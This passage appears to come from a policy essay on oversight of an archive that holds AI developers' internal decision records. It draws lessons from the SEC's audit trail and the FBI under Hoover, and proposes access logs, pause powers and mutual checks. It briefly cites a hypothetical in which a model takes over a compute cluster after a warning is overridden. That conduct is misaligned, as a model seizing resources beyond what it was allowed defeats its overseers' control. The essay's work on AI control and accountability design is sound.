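| Cost to build | $37.5 million to $65 million | $518 million by the end of 2022 |
| Cost to run each year | About $36 million to $56 million | Nearly $200 million in 2023, $248 million in the first 2025 budget, $156 million in the 2026 budget |

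The archive estimated earlier to cost about $20 million a year could also exceed its estimate. If it did so by as much as the 2025 budget did, it would cost about $89 million a year. Large developers could still afford that, but the proposed $500 million endowment would not cover it.

The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the company that runs the database, and they vote on its affairs. Brokers help pay for the database but can only advise the company. In 2023, the SEC approved a plan that let the exchanges pass all their costs on to brokers. A trade association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued. In *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled the plan. It found that the SEC hadn't justified the change and had relied on 2016 cost estimates that had proved wrong. The court didn't decide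 whether the database itself was lawful.

The SEC approved a new funding plan in March 2026, and the same two parties challenged it in the same court. *Brief of Senator Tom Cotton and 11 Other Members of Congress* (Cotton, 2026) supports them.

An AI archive would have a similar problem, because the developers would pay for it but shouldn't control it. One solution is to give them no say over who sees the records but let them challenge the budget before an arbitrator, since the archive's managers would have little reason to save money if they never had to justify their spending.

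The original plan would have collected investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. The SEC dropped the social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020. In February 2025 it stopped requiring names, addresses and years of birth for US individuals. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreign investors and companies, and let the exchanges delete what they had already collected. A class action filed in 2024 accuses the SEC of illegally gathering private information. Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* (2024) reports that the SEC asked the court to pause the case in June 2025, and in February 2026 the court extended the pause to July.

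Each investor now appears in the database under a code. A regulator who wants the investor's name has to ask the broker, who normally has ten business days to answer. This makes it harder to browse for a particular person, but it also slows investigations and moves some of the risk to the brokers' answers. In the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), an industry group points out that one answer can contain tens of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. An archive that seals names separately should release them one at a time.

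The SEC also asked the public how to prevent a "bad actor" on its own staff or at an exchange from using the database to target people out of personal, competitive or political hostility. It asked whether it should publish how many officials use the database and for what purposes. The database already had strict access controls, including identity checks and logs of user activity, but the SEC was still asking these questions about six years after the database began operating. An archive should answer them before it accepts any files.

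In March, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old and capped spending. On November 20, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and fund it with money from Congress. According to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would replace 29 owners with one and restrict the data to authorised regulatory staff for regulatory purposes. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, argued for direct SEC control in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. The public can comment until 60 days after the proposal's official publication. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

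Direct control by a single agency should make it clearer who is to blame for an overrun. That may be a good tradeoff for records of stock trades. Such control would suit an AI archive less well, because a single agency is a poor check on the head of its own government.

### Which restraints are worth their cost

Having several holders protects against suppression, but it can make theft more likely. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of a serious break-in in a given year. If three holders each have a readable copy, the chance that thieves get into at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A better arrangement gives all three the sealed files, which are useless to a thief without the key, and divides the few readable files among them by developer. No holder could then destroy the only copy or read files from every developer.

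A tamper-evident log of every access is probably the most valuable restraint on the list. It should include searches that found nothing, failed attempts and every exported file. The holder would send summaries to outside witnesses, as the developer does for its own log. Each developer should receive the entries about its own files, because it has a strong reason to read them closely. A delay of perhaps 90 days would keep it from learning at once what investigators suspected. The log would still not record what readers remember or tell a friend.

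The record holder could publish the number of requests it receives and refuses each year at almost no cost. For example, it might report that prosecutors made 12 requests and it refused three. The figures would leave out informal pressure. They might also be vague about secret government demands. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad bands starting at zero, so readers can't tell two demands from none.

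Panel members and keyholders, like the head, should serve fixed terms that end in different years. Otherwise one government or group of donors could replace all of them at once.

Archive staff who hope to work for a developer may not want to offend it. The archive could impose a cooling-off period that bars staff from working for developers for two years after they leave, but it would have to compensate them. If nine of its 45 staff left each year and each received half of a $300,000 salary for two years, the archive would be paying 18 former employees at any time, at a cost of $2.7 million a year, or about 13% of its estimated budget. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop people from changing jobs, so this restriction may need a statute.

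Setting deletion dates for files limits how long they can be stolen or misused. But deletion could also help a guilty developer hide what it did, and some abuses come to light only after many years. The archive could delete personal material and unproven complaints about named people after two or three years, and keep decision records permanently. It should suspend deletion of any record that an open request might cover, and keep the fingerprint of everything it deletes. The FBI's name checks show why old, unverified allegations should be deleted soonest.

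Outside inspectors could compare the access log with the approved requests and test whether the holder can still restore its files. They would rarely need to read the records. They could also send a false request, such as a call from somebody who claims to work for a minister and wants a quick look at a rival's file. If the staff comply, the test will have exposed a weakness that a review of the paperwork might not show.

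The developer has a right of appeal, and the people in the records need one too. The people whose names the White House sent to the FBI could not object because they didn't know about the checks. The holder should tell people when somebody has read a record about them, after a delay if they are suspects. They could then add a correction or complain to the arbitrator. With thousands of names in the files, this could take a lot of staff time.

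If money ran short, it would be better to cut the cooling-off payments than the access log or the inspections. An ambitious employee may do some harm, but the record holder could do much more if nobody can check how it uses the files.

### Signs that something is wrong

Outsiders won't hear a threat made over lunch, but they may notice its effects. Each of these signs could also have an innocent cause.

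| What an observer might notice | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The head stays on after the fixed term | Nobody suitable has applied | Ask who agreed to the extension and whether the archive has files on them |
| The holder never refuses one kind of requester | Those requests are well prepared | Let inspectors read a sample |
| Searches for named people increase, but incidents don't | One large investigation | Match the searches to approved requests |
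| Leaks repeatedly hurt the archive's critics | The critics have more to hide | Trace the marked copies |
| One developer never attracts a critical finding | It is well run | Have another reader examine some of its records |
| Officials criticise the archive privately but never in public | They have no strong view | Ask them in a confidential survey |
| The archive takes on a new task without public discussion | An emergency | Publish who asked for it and why |

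Several of these signs were visible at the FBI. Hoover was due to retire at 70, but Presidents Johnson and Nixon both signed orders letting him stay. According to the Church Committee, political misuse of the FBI was more extensive under these two presidents than before. An observer at the time would have had good reason to ask whether either president kept Hoover on because of the files, though this evidence doesn't prove it.

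A single sign means little, but if two or three involve the same person or company, the inspectors should investigate without waiting for their next scheduled visit.

### Should the holder be able to stop a developer?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that outside scrutiny is too weak without the power to stop anything. They want an independent supervisor inside each developer with authority over a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, and letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment. Concerns would go first to a senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Developers would take the early warnings seriously, knowing that an order could follow.

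One practical reason to give the record holder this power is that it may be the first outsider to receive evidence of danger. A holder with readable decision records could have seen that Webb had overridden a warning, and could then have ordered a delay before the model took over the cluster. If the holder had needed to persuade another organisation first, the 80 minutes between her entry and the handover might have run out. A day's delay would have done the company little harm, because its staff could have kept scheduling jobs as before.

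But the power to halt a training run would make every abuse by the holder more serious. A remark over lunch about Webb's old entry would be far more frightening from somebody with that power. Companies and governments would have much more reason to try to control the holder, and developers would have more reason to send it as little as possible.

The record holder might influence a developer without threatening it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* observes that companies whose business depends on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. It also warns that the access an evaluator needs to check a model can be used to shape the model. A developer that needed the holder's goodwill for its next training run might start adjusting its models to suit the political preferences of the holder's staff.

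Combining the roles would also make the records less reliable as evidence. Suppose the holder reads Lind's warning and decides not to intervene, and the model then causes serious damage. When an inquiry examines why nobody acted, the holder will control the records that show its own mistake. It would then have the same motive to get rid of them as the executive whom the archive was meant to restrain.

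Someone with the power to stop a developer may not use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The argument about corrupted evidence seems decisive, so the record holder should not be able to order a pause itself. It should be able to send an urgent alert to a separate body, which could order a 24-hour pause. The pause would end automatically unless a larger panel extended it. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest similar limits for their supervisor, including a quick appeal and a published reason for every override. The separate body would send copies of its decisions to the record holder, so that each organisation kept evidence about the other.

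A holder could still gain power over a developer by accident. If the developer's cluster will not start a job without a receipt signed by the holder, the holder can stop the developer's work by withholding receipts. A machine should therefore issue them automatically without examining the record, and a second holder should be able to issue them if the first fails. If both are out of service for more than, say, ten minutes, the developer should be able to continue, as long as it logs the gap and sends the missing records later.

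### Who watches the watcher?

All these restraints depend on people who might also be corrupt. Inspectors can check the record holder, but someone then has to check the inspectors, and so on. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that there is "no last checker, only the next one". The body they propose to judge developers' answers about who controls AI would publish its own funding, decisions and mistakes. It would close after two years if no developer or investor took part.

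An archive could adopt the first of these ideas, as METR did when it published its security failures. Its mandate could also expire every ten years unless an independent review renewed it. If the review went badly, the archive would have to pass its files to a successor rather than simply close, because someone would still need to look after them.

Adding more inspecting bodies soon stops helping. Suppose each body would independently catch 80% of abuses, but there is a 2% chance that something they share, such as a funder, has corrupted all of them. One body would miss about 22% of abuses, two would miss 6%, three would miss 2.8%, and four would miss 2.2%. Three bodies without that shared risk would miss only 0.8%. After the second or third body, money is better spent on making the existing ones more independent than on adding another.

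The other answer is to have each body watch some of the others, so that none is at the top. James Madison made a similar argument for the separate branches of the US government in 1788. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for AI, with developers, governments, investors and customers each applying a different kind of pressure. The Foundation for American Innovation applies the idea to secret loyalties, and wants an evaluator accountable to Congress to check for models that favour the president.

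Each check could go to whoever would suffer from the abuse it is meant to catch. Developers would receive the log of who had read their files and would watch it for misuse of their secrets. Inspectors appointed by a legislature would look for favours to the executive branch. Developers' employees would have receipts, so they could report records missing from the archive. Each group would only need to care about its own interests, not be honest in general.

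A circle of inspecting bodies fails if its members decide to protect one another. Two bodies that inspect each other every year may each be lenient in the hope of being treated the same way. This is less likely if a body's inspector never comes from an organisation that the body itself inspects.

Oversight can also fail if the record holder has power over its overseers. The president and Congress were both supposed to control the FBI, but the president's staff wanted what was in its files and members of Congress were afraid of it. The Senate's full investigation began only in 1975, three years after the death of J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's longtime director. An archive must therefore avoid collecting secrets about the people who oversee it. This may be difficult because congressional offices mostly use the same commercial AI products as the public, according to the Foundation for American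 Innovation. A developer's logs of customer conversations could include a senator's draft speeches and private questions, so the archive should leave out customer conversations. If an inspector or panel member once worked for a developer, a different holder should keep the records about that person.
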